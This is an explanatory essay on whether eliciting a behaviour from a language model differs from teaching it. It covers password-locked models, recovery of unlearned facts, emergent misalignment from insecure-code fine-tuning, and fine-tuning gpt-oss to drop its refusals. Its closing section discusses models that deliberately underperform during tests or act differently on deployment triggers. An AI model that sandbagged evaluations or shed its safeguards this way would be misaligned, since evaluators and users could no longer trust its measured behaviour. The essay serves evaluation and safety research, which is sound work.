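The training method affects what the model stores. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO. At equal accuracy, the adapter stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples under supervised fine-tuning as under GRPO. They also planted two-digit secrets in some of the training answers. The adapter stored 92 percent of the secret bits under supervised fine-tuning and none under GRPO, because the model rarely produced a secret that the reward could reinforce.

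For some kinds of reinforcement learning, it is easy to calculate an upper limit on the information absorbed. In the expert iteration that Greenblatt and colleagues used on password-locked models, each cycle kept 64 of 640 answers. If Bob can generate the same 640 answers from a shared random seed, Alice only has to tell him which 64 to keep. There are about 2²⁹⁶ ways to choose them, so she sends at most 14,800 bits over 50 cycles, or less than 2 kilobytes. This limit applies to the information the grades could have added and doesn't count the work of generating the answers.

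EDL also measures prediction rather than understanding. Donoway and colleagues stress that a model may predict labels better because it has learned a general method, found a statistical regularity, or memorized something that recurs in the test. All three can give the same EDL. A lower loss also does not always mean more success at the task. A model that learns to predict the wording of worked solutions can absorb many bits without getting more of the final answers right.

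## Whether elicitation and learning differ in kind or in degree

All the measures so far produce a number, whereas "elicited" and "taught" sound like two different things that can happen to a model. One could argue that the numbers make this distinction unnecessary:

1. Eliciting a behavior and teaching it differ only in how much the intervention has to supply.
2. That amount can take any value from almost nothing up to the baseline cost.
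3. No budget within this range is special.
4. Different resources can rank behaviors differently, so there isn't even a single scale to divide.

If so, "elicited" and "learned" are names for regions of a scale, much like "cheap" and "expensive".

Human memory gives some support to the second step. In *Memory* (1885), the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables by heart, waited, and timed how long he needed to learn them again. He saved about 58 percent of the original time after 20 minutes, 34 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month. These figures don't reveal a moment when he stopped having the list in memory. The same fraction applies to a language model:

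share saved = 1 − (elicitation cost / baseline cost)

We can also imagine a series of models, each pretrained on one fewer document about some subject than the model before it. The first model knows the subject well, and the last has never read about it. The effort needed to bring out the knowledge rises along the series, perhaps steeply in places, but it would be surprising if removing a single document turned elicitation into learning.

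The third step is nearly right. At a share of 0, the low end of the scale, the pretrained model contributes nothing, and at 1 the behavior needs no intervention. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled budget to use as a threshold between these ends. A threshold can still suit a particular purpose. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorized only if a prompt shorter than the text produces it.

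### Filtered and suppressed knowledge

The fourth step needs two models whose ranking reverses when the resource changes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They also trained a model on the unfiltered data and then suppressed the same knowledge with circuit-breaking, which disrupts internal activity on chosen inputs.

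They tested the models on questions about related but harmless biology:

| Intervention | Filtered model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Good results | Poor results |
| Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text | No improvement | Rapid recovery |
| Fine-tuning on scientific text about the subject | Strong resistance | Much earlier recovery |

With a passage in the prompt, the filtered model is closer to answering correctly. With fine-tuning, the circuit-broken model is closer.

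This supports the fourth step less than it seems to, because answering from a passage and answering from memory are arguably two behaviors. Each passage also helps with only one question. A single prompt covering all 1,000 test questions would need 1,000 abstracts, perhaps 250,000 tokens, which is far more than fits in these models' context windows.

Comparing costs across resources also reveals a difference between the two models that a single cost would hide, even though no budget separates them. Fine-tuning on general text brings back suppressed knowledge in one model but can't supply the knowledge missing from the other.

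The filtered models lack the knowledge largely because their training data was filtered, and they withstood a lot of further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, taking about 17 hours on two GPUs. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. But 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the tokens used in the original training, so the experiment doesn't establish how much training it would take to restore the knowledge fully.

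Teaching a pretrained model nearly always draws on something it already has. Even these models can read English and know some general biology, so they should need far less training to learn the missing material than a model with random weights would. Their share saved would therefore be above zero even for facts they have never seen.

Scores can also rise without a model recovering or learning any facts. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the models' scores on knowledge tests often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models exploit patterns in the tests. The original benchmark had such patterns, and always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 percent on it. The researchers had removed many guessable questions from their own tests, but some shortcuts evidently remained.

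### Recovering unlearned facts

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. If a little fine-tuning on the removed facts restores the model's performance, the facts may have still been in its weights, or the fine-tuning may have taught them again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separate these possibilities by fine-tuning a model on some of the facts and testing it on others that nobody could infer from them. If the other facts come back, the fine-tuning can't have supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues list this work among the studies in which such fine-tuning undid existing safeguards. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues likewise fine-tuned on only ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the abilities that one unlearning method had suppressed.

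Knowledge can actually be removed from a model, at least on a small scale. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a new network to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. The new network copied the visible behavior but little of the hidden knowledge, and it was slower to relearn that knowledge. Two models can therefore give similar answers yet need very different amounts of training to relearn what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments covered models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

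### Two clusters with a vague border

A defender of the distinction can accept that the resources needed to produce a behavior vary continuously. Noon and midnight are different even though no exact minute separates day from night. If most behaviors require either very few resources or a great many, "elicited" and "taught" could describe two real groups with some unclear cases in between. Donoway and colleagues found that pre-teaching reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100, which hints at such a gap.

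However, the evidence that elicitation and learning form two groups is thin, because researchers have mostly compared clear examples of each, such as arithmetic a model has practiced and facts from after its training ended. The costs in these examples are far apart, but that gap could come from leaving out intermediate cases, just as measuring only toddlers and adults would make human height appear to fall into two clusters.

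A single behavior can also cross a gap of this size when we raise the success level, as happened with Olmo3 32B's last few points on school mathematics. Any division into clusters would therefore apply only at a fixed success level.

A better test would choose several hundred behaviors without regard to whether a model is likely to have them, then measure the cost of getting the model to produce each one, using the same methods and the same success level. Two peaks in the distribution of costs would support a difference in kind, while one broad peak would suggest that the apparent gap came from the choice of examples. No published study has measured costs on this scale.

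### The limit of reweighting

Li and Liu look for the border in the mechanism of training, which they treat as a reweighting of the base model's responses. For supervised fine-tuning, they express the pressure on a response y to a prompt x as an "effective energy":

E(x, y) = −β ln [p_demo(y | x) / p_base(y | x)]

Here p_demo is the response's probability in the demonstrations, p_base is its probability under the base model, and β sets the scale. Training favors responses with low energy. If the demonstrations contain a response with a base probability of zero, the fraction is infinite and reweighting cannot explain the change. Li and Liu place the border between elicitation and creation at this point.

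A real language model never gives a response a probability of zero, because a softmax never assigns one. Suppose a response has a probability of 1/2 in the demonstrations. The natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the base model's is about 8.5 if the base probability is 10⁻⁴, about 91 if it is 10⁻⁴⁰, and about 920 if it is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The logarithm keeps growing as the base probability falls, but it stays finite.

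For this reason, Li and Liu rely in practice on accessible support. Its limits depend partly on the compute budget, so their practical border between elicitation and learning does too.

Two kinds of training can cost the same but differ in where the content of the behavior comes from. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward selects among answers that the model wrote itself, while training on another model's worked solutions may introduce steps that the base model would never have produced.

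Classifying a behavior as elicited or learned by its origin can also give the opposite result from classifying it by how many bits or how much sampling it requires. The name of a singer who became famous after a model's pretraining is new to the model but takes very few bits to add. The share saved corrects for this, since storing the name without a model would take about as few. Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single mathematics problem, which took a great deal of sampling even though nearly all of the resulting skill must have come from the model.

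Content that the model supplies differs in kind from content that the intervention supplies. But most training combines the two, and the proportion is a matter of degree. Experimenters can test where a behavior comes from by leaving its content out of the training data. For example, models have recovered unlearned facts after fine-tuning on data that didn't contain those facts.

### Competence and performance

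Another reply is that a low elicitation cost is evidence that a capability is present, but isn't what it means for the capability to be present. The account in Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) supports this reply. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may make mistakes in a dark room or when distracted, but he still has the skill. Cognitive scientists call the underlying skill "competence" and its use on a given occasion "performance".

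Harding and Sharadin use a conditional definition to apply the distinction to machines. A model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt and sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds across the relevant inputs whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call such an output "trying" for convenience, without claiming that the model has a will.

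One way to test whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the input and see how the output changes. If a model is adding when it answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change if 23 is replaced with 24, but not if the question is reworded. A prompt that begins "Whatever I ask, output 57" also produces the right answer, but the answer stays the same when the numbers change, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

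This answers part of the triviality objection without a budget. An intervention that supplies the answers fails the test because the output depends on the wrong things. Harding and Sharadin also imagine UNIFORM, a program that picks every token at random, and hold that very few claims about its abilities are true.

The definition also separates two effects of prompting. Examples in a prompt can make a model attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step can make its attempts more successful. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks and leaves most of its abilities intact.

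If latent behaviors are defined by how much compute it takes to elicit them, a fine-tuned model counts as a different model from the original. But if the fine-tuning took very little compute, that is indirect evidence that the original probably had the ability already. Under this definition, tuning a model and training a new one from its weights differ only in degree.

The definition itself allows for degrees, since a model can succeed more or less reliably and over a wider or narrower range of inputs. It also has trouble with a model that training has made completely unable to attempt a task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but we would hardly say that it can do the task. To handle such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action leading to success be "practically available" to the model. They measure availability by the probability of the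 outputs that count as that action, and this probability is one of the elicitation costs we started with.

Fine-tuning raises another problem for this definition. Suppose no prompt gets a circuit-broken model to answer biology questions, but fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text does. The definition implies that the original model lacked the ability, because fine-tuning is not one of the background conditions. Yet the low cost of recovering the ability is supposed to be evidence that the model had it. A definition based on cost avoids this conflict because it permits fine-tuning as an intervention.

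### Fragile glass and soluble salt

Fragility and solubility are also conditional properties. A fragile glass would break if struck, and a soluble substance would dissolve if put in water. Both properties come in degrees. At room temperature, a liter of water dissolves about 360 grams of table salt, 2.5 grams of gypsum and 0.002 grams of silver chloride. Chemists call salt soluble and silver chloride insoluble, but the cutoff is a convention.

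A substance's solubility is the amount of it that would dissolve, so the amount that does dissolve is more than evidence of its solubility. The structure of the crystal explains that amount, but it is a separate matter that chemists can study on its own.

The same division answers the reply about evidence. A latent behavior is a disposition, so for a given class of interventions, being latent just means that the behavior can be elicited at low cost. The stored facts or internal mechanisms that make the cost low are the model's equivalent of the crystal structure. The cost is only evidence about those facts or mechanisms, and other evidence could outweigh it.

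Fragility is a disposition, and a vase wrapped in bubble wrap still has it, though the vase is hard to break. Harding and Sharadin treat a perfect output filter as the same kind of packaging. The model keeps its general ability, but the system made up of the model and the filter lacks it. With circuit-breaking, the ability and whatever suppresses it are in the same weights, so there is no obvious way to separate them.

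In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), the philosopher C. B. Martin described a device that makes a dead electrical wire live at the moment a conductor touches it, so anyone who tests the wire finds a current even though it was dead until then. Fine-tuning can likewise give a model the ability it was meant to reveal. A small fine-tuning budget limits how much the test can add, and leaving the tested content out of the fine-tuning data is a further safeguard.

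### Abilities that plain prompts don't reveal

The second step of the argument assumes that costs change smoothly. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found a sharp change during training, though they studied small image generators rather than language models. They trained the models to draw large red, large blue and small red circles on request, then asked for a small blue circle, which the training data never included.

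In some of the five training runs, the models began to reliably draw a small blue object in response to a plain request after about 8,000 training steps, but in the others the plain request never worked. Two other methods succeeded in every run from about 6,000 steps. One added or subtracted the components for "blue" and "small" in the model's internal representation. The other exaggerated the color in the request, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

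A stronger prompt than the usual one could bring out the ability as early in training as an internal intervention could. Neither method worked before that point. The loss and accuracy curves did not clearly show when the change happened.

The researchers also took the request-processing part of a finished model and put it into earlier versions. This began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods, which suggests that the models first learned to vary size and color independently and only later learned to do so in response to ordinary requests. In a test with photographs of faces, internal interventions began to produce a woman with a hat at around 500,000 steps, while plain requests for one still failed after 2 million.

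This case offers the strongest support here for a difference in kind. Something changed in the models at around 6,000 steps that made several low-resource interventions effective at once. Park and colleagues suggest that this is a phase transition, like water freezing. But they tested only a few interventions, so another might have worked earlier. The task also had just two properties with two values each. A broad skill such as writing proofs may consist of many small abilities that appear at different times, so the total resources needed to elicit it could fall smoothly even if each ability appeared suddenly.

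### New combinations of old skills

A small blue circle combines two things that the models had already learned separately. Language models constantly face such combinations. For example, a model may be able to explain photosynthesis and write sonnets without ever having read a sonnet about photosynthesis.

Suppose a model has 1,000 separate skills, which form 499,500 pairs. Identifying one pair takes about 19 bits. If a short instruction naming both skills is enough to make the model combine them, the instruction has supplied little beyond the choice of pair, and it makes sense to call the result elicited even though the text is new. If the model can use each skill alone but needs thousands of examples to use them together, it was missing a way of combining them. We can estimate the missing part by taking the information needed to elicit both skills together and subtracting the information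 needed to elicit each one separately.

Models can learn to combine skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts that each used two or three language skills, such as metaphor. The models became better at writing texts that used four or five, including skills that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. The training therefore made many combinations easier to elicit without demonstrating them. Whether we call a new combination elicited or learned can depend on whether we count that training as part of the effort needed to produce it.

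### Broad behavior from narrow training

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did.

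The training data contained no such answers, so the model must have supplied their content, presumably from pretraining text about villains and fanatics. In a control, the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the broad change didn't occur. The training seems to have drawn on an association the model already had between secretly harming a user and being malicious in general.

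Later work found that the necessary change can be very small. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, using narrow datasets such as bad medical advice. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that they could increase or reduce the effect by adjusting the model's internal activity along certain directions, including one they associated with a "toxic persona". They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. The demonstrations still mattered, since Betley and colleagues got less misalignment with 500 different examples than with 6,000, even with the same number of training steps.

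How much it takes to elicit a behavior depends on how we define the behavior. A one-sentence prompt is enough to make a model write a villain's lines. Giving malicious answers to ordinary questions is a different behavior because it covers different inputs, and here it required fine-tuning the weights. The content was latent in both cases, but fine-tuning added a tendency to produce it unasked. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, training changed what the model tries to do more than what it can do.

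A low elicitation cost for malice means that a small change could produce malicious behavior. It doesn't show that the original model was secretly malicious, because a small change might also produce the opposite behavior. We could say that the model leans toward malice only if malice had a lower elicitation cost than comparable alternatives, such as unusual honesty or excessive caution, measured with the same methods and at the same success level.

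### Better methods and unchanged models

Defining latent behaviors by how much it takes to elicit them has the odd consequence that a behavior can seem to become more latent while the model's weights stay the same. This would happen if, for example, the best known method needed sixteen demonstrations to elicit the behavior and a year later somebody invented one that needed four.

If the definition covers every possible method, only our knowledge has changed. Four demonstrations were always enough, and sixteen was an upper bound that turned out to be too high. On this reading, we should say that eliciting the latent behavior takes *at most* sixteen demonstrations, and expect that number to fall.

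If the definition covers only a list of named methods, adding a method changes the definition. The old and new costs can then both be correct, because they are measured under different definitions.

The cost itself can change if it includes the effort of finding an intervention, because once someone publishes a prompt that took a month to find, others don't have to search for it. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. A key loses its power to open a door when a locksmith replaces the lock, although the key stays the same. How easily people can elicit a behavior is also extrinsic, since it depends on their tools and knowledge as well as on the model.

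Program length can have this problem too, even though it ignores the search, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count the code in Python's libraries. If developers add a new elicitation method to one of those libraries, a program can use the method without containing it, and the shortest program for the task may really become shorter. To compare program lengths measured in different years, researchers would have to keep the same version of the software or count the added code.

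## Which budgets matter for safety

A safety assessment has to specify whose tools and knowledge it has in mind. A behavior that takes 3,000 demonstrations and a day of fine-tuning is out of reach for someone typing into a chat window, but not for a team that has downloaded the weights. The relevant budget is the one that somebody, or some process, could actually pay:

| Who or what pays | Main resource | Example of a budget |
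|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, with nobody seeking the behavior | Samples | A billion queries |
| A user trying to bring the behavior out | Prompts, hours and tokens | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Someone who holds the weights | Data and computing time | From 8 GPU-hours to over a million dollars |
| The developer's later training | All the data and compute of the run | 147,000 GPU-hours |

The last figure comes from Lambert and is for DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning. The budget in one row can be enough to elicit a behavior even when the budget in another is not. For example, a password-locked model almost never shows its hidden skill in ordinary use, but a few demonstrations can unlock it.

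### Rare behaviors in ordinary use

If a model shows a harmful behavior with probability 10⁻⁸ per query, we should expect an average of 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ = 10 cases over a billion queries, and the chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. A test with 10,000 queries has a 1-in-10,000 chance of showing a case. If a developer runs a million test queries and sees no cases, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which still allows up to about 3,000 cases in a billion queries.

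An average rate of 10⁻⁸ can also mean either that every query carries the same tiny risk or that one query in ten million produces the behavior 10 percent of the time. In the second case, a user who comes across one of these queries can repeat it and will probably see the behavior within about ten tries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation between queries to predict failures that a test is too small to show. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's response shows the behavior, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They then convert each probability p into a score

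ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the three kinds of tail that extreme value theory allows, the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score above ψ, so ψ is roughly the highest score to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

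Suppose the top 1 percent of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in n has shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line fit holds, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. The forecast elicitation probability is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2 percent, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000.

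To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most experiments, the behavior was producing one specific sentence of instructions, because they could compute the probability of a fixed sentence from the model's token probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

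The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, this rose to 86 percent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 percent and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the misses were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those large misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

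In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled responses to 10,000 queries and counted any response that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and forecast how strongly the worst of them would push the model, in multiple-choice questions, toward choices such as seeking power. Those forecasts had an average error of 0.05.

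These tests reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, while a widely used model answers billions of queries. The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't cover a user who learns from each refusal and changes the next request.

Jones and colleagues point out that searching for behaviors with optimized prompts or fine-tuning can find some that are too rare to ever come up in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. The number of demonstrations needed to elicit a behavior therefore can't replace an estimate of how often it will occur unprompted.

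### What users can buy with tokens

A user who wants a behavior can rewrite the prompt, spend hours on the problem, or pay for the model to work longer. The last option has become important for agents, models that use tools such as a command line to take many actions in a row.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks in one set of cybersecurity problems only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed up to 50 million. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running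 the agent.

AISI describes success rates as rising roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 3 points, an attacker with a thousand times the evaluator's budget (about ten doublings) would have a success rate about 30 points higher than the evaluator measured. The evaluation might then greatly understate what the attackers who matter for safety can do.

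Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to choose a small budget. AISI caps some tests at 2.5 million tokens because the models would otherwise succeed too often to be compared. It acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, on simulated networks, it allowed 100 million tokens and reported that performance was still rising at that limit.

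*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends publishing the whole curve for this reason. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluation has measured only part of what the model can do under that setup. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because either the model can't use more tokens or the setup is stopping it.

The setup includes the scaffold, the program that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and organizes its steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. One scaffold used a different web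 tool, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from structured scaffolds than the smaller Anthropic models did.

The evaluation organization METR found much less variation in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It then resampled the data to allow for chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7 percent of samples, and with GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

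Both results make sense if a bad scaffold greatly reduces a model's performance while good ones perform about equally. An older case study by METR (2024) is consistent with this, since two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's most basic agent when all three used the same model. One reasonable scaffold may therefore get an evaluator close to what a skilled user could achieve, but the evaluator has to try several to find out.

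The target of an attack can also limit the budget. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset from ones that remember earlier attempts. An attacker who has a copy of a program can try to break it thousands of times, so success in one of 1,000 samples is enough. A live login page may lock the account after a few failures, so attacking it requires a behavior that works almost every time.

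### What holders of the weights can do

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone fine-tune it. Wei and colleagues estimated what an attacker could do with very little computing time and no outside help. They allowed 8 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, or the equivalent spread over several. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that costs $24.

Their agent used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve security puzzles from a competition for high school students. The attacker could draw more samples, allow more rounds of interaction, have the model revise its own prompt after a failure, fine-tune it on its own successful solutions, or have it redesign the agent's workflow. Within the 8 hours, the best use of these options raised the success rate by more than 40 percent relative to the original agent's. All the improvement came from the model and from automatic checks of whether a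 puzzle had been solved. The puzzles are easy and the test set has only 36, so the result is better evidence of how few resources an improvement can require than of how dangerous this particular agent is.

OpenAI considered a much richer attacker before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data, and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of the model.

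Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests first reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly zero. Its scores on a general science benchmark stayed about the same.

For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public, internal and synthetic datasets. They built one dataset to teach it to find errors in laboratory protocols, because it was furthest behind experts at that task in early tests. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles with access to a terminal and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

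The biology training improved many scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. The model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It scored below o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's services, on every internal biology test but one, where it led by a point. On four external tests it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

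The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless given hints. Supervised fine-tuning and several ways of choosing among multiple attempts each added no more than 4 points. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to reach 75 percent on the professional set. They think a wealthy attacker could make that many tries when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

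Removing the refusals took little effort because the model already had the underlying abilities, while eliciting the missing skills took much more. This is to be expected when a developer has already trained a model heavily. The researchers attribute most of the cybersecurity failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, that earlier training was meant to correct.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from this testing that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

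For an open model, the budget should be an expert's, even if the person who causes harm is a novice. One skilled team can fine-tune the model and publish the result, and the novice then only has to download it. The novice therefore needs neither a seven-figure budget nor the expertise that Wallace and colleagues report needing to assemble some of their datasets.

Wallace and colleagues note that their estimate could be too low because they used small datasets and simple scaffolds, and because further pretraining on biology documents might add knowledge that reinforcement learning can't. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before pretraining gpt-oss, but this seems to have made little difference, since the model did about as well on biology as a similar model without the cut. O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect, but they tested much stricter filtering, so the two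 results don't conflict.

The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so their comparisons with other open models understate what an attacker could do with those models. This makes the added risk of releasing gpt-oss look larger than it was. They also warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could eventually raise the total risk to a dangerous level.

### Later training for other purposes

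A developer usually keeps training a model after the first evaluation, and can bring out a dangerous behavior while trying to improve something else. Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far outside the intended task, as when models fine-tuned on poems or recipes learned to follow instructions. The relevant budget is therefore all the training the developer plans to do before the next test. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 18,000 times the 8 GPU-hours that Wei and colleagues allowed.

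METR measured such an effect in GPT-4. On a varied set of agent tasks that METR had not used during development, the base model succeeded 5 percent of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded 30 percent, both with the same simple scaffold. That gain was similar to the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. METR's improvements to the prompts, tools and choice of actions then raised the success rate to 38 percent, but this further gain wasn't statistically significant. An evaluator who had tested only the base model would have missed most of the capability that OpenAI's training later elicited. However, METR had spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompt, so part of the gain from 5 to 30 percent may reflect weak elicitation of the base model.

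AI systems can also do some of this work. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the model proposed changes to its own workflow, and the program recorded how well each version performed. If models take over more of the research that improves them, they may try far more interventions than human researchers have time for. The evaluator's budget would then have to grow with automated research, even if nobody directs that research at the dangerous behavior.

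Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after some enhancement, such as a new tool or a better prompt. If an unenhanced model would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = C′ / C

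In one example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a fine-tuned copy picked the best. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Fine-tuning the copy took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but the method increased the compute needed to answer each question about 200-fold.

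Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. They ran no experiments and took their data from the papers that introduced each technique, and the researchers behind those papers had an incentive to choose favorable benchmarks. The gain also behaves oddly as a measure where extra training compute improves performance little. For example, they estimate that the same fine-tuning on scientific papers was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1,700 on one mathematics benchmark and by 5 on another.

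Their survey covers the techniques of 2023, many of which developers now build into a model before release. There may still be as much to gain afterwards. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting paper by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with little elicitation effort and 62.2 percent with more. AISI's results suggest that newer models also make better use of large token budgets. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tries to project such gains over time but, by its own account, involves a lot of guesswork.

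### Bounding people and bounding inputs

So far, evaluators have asked what people could get a model to do. Josh Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Redwood Research) separates this from the question of what a model might do if something in its deployment inputs triggers behavior that never appeared in testing.

Clymer calls the first kind of testing *human-bounding elicitation*. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, stands in for the people who might misuse the model. If the team has at least as much skill, labor and equipment as those people, its best result is a reasonable bound on what they could achieve. His example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone.

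The second kind is *generalization-bounding elicitation*. Here the evaluator needs a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the original might in deployment. One way to get it is to fine-tune the model to do as well as it can on the dangerous task.

The attacker's budget is not a useful measure in this second case. A model might hold back during tests but stop when it reads a recent date or a real customer's files. Such an input appears in deployment without anyone's effort, but the evaluator doesn't know what it is and may never guess it. Fine-tuning lets the evaluator elicit the same behavior without knowing the trigger, but it takes more resources than supplying the trigger would.

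For this to work, Clymer argues, several things have to be true:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalizes underperformance.
3. Training against underperformance removes it, including on the test tasks.

The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on the task that asks it to collude with another model, and that task is in the test half, training will not address the underperformance.

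The second fails when people can't demonstrate or recognize the model's best work. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to match its demonstrators, who may be worse at the task than the model is or may use methods that suit people better than machines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, graders may be unable to tell a mediocre answer from an excellent one.

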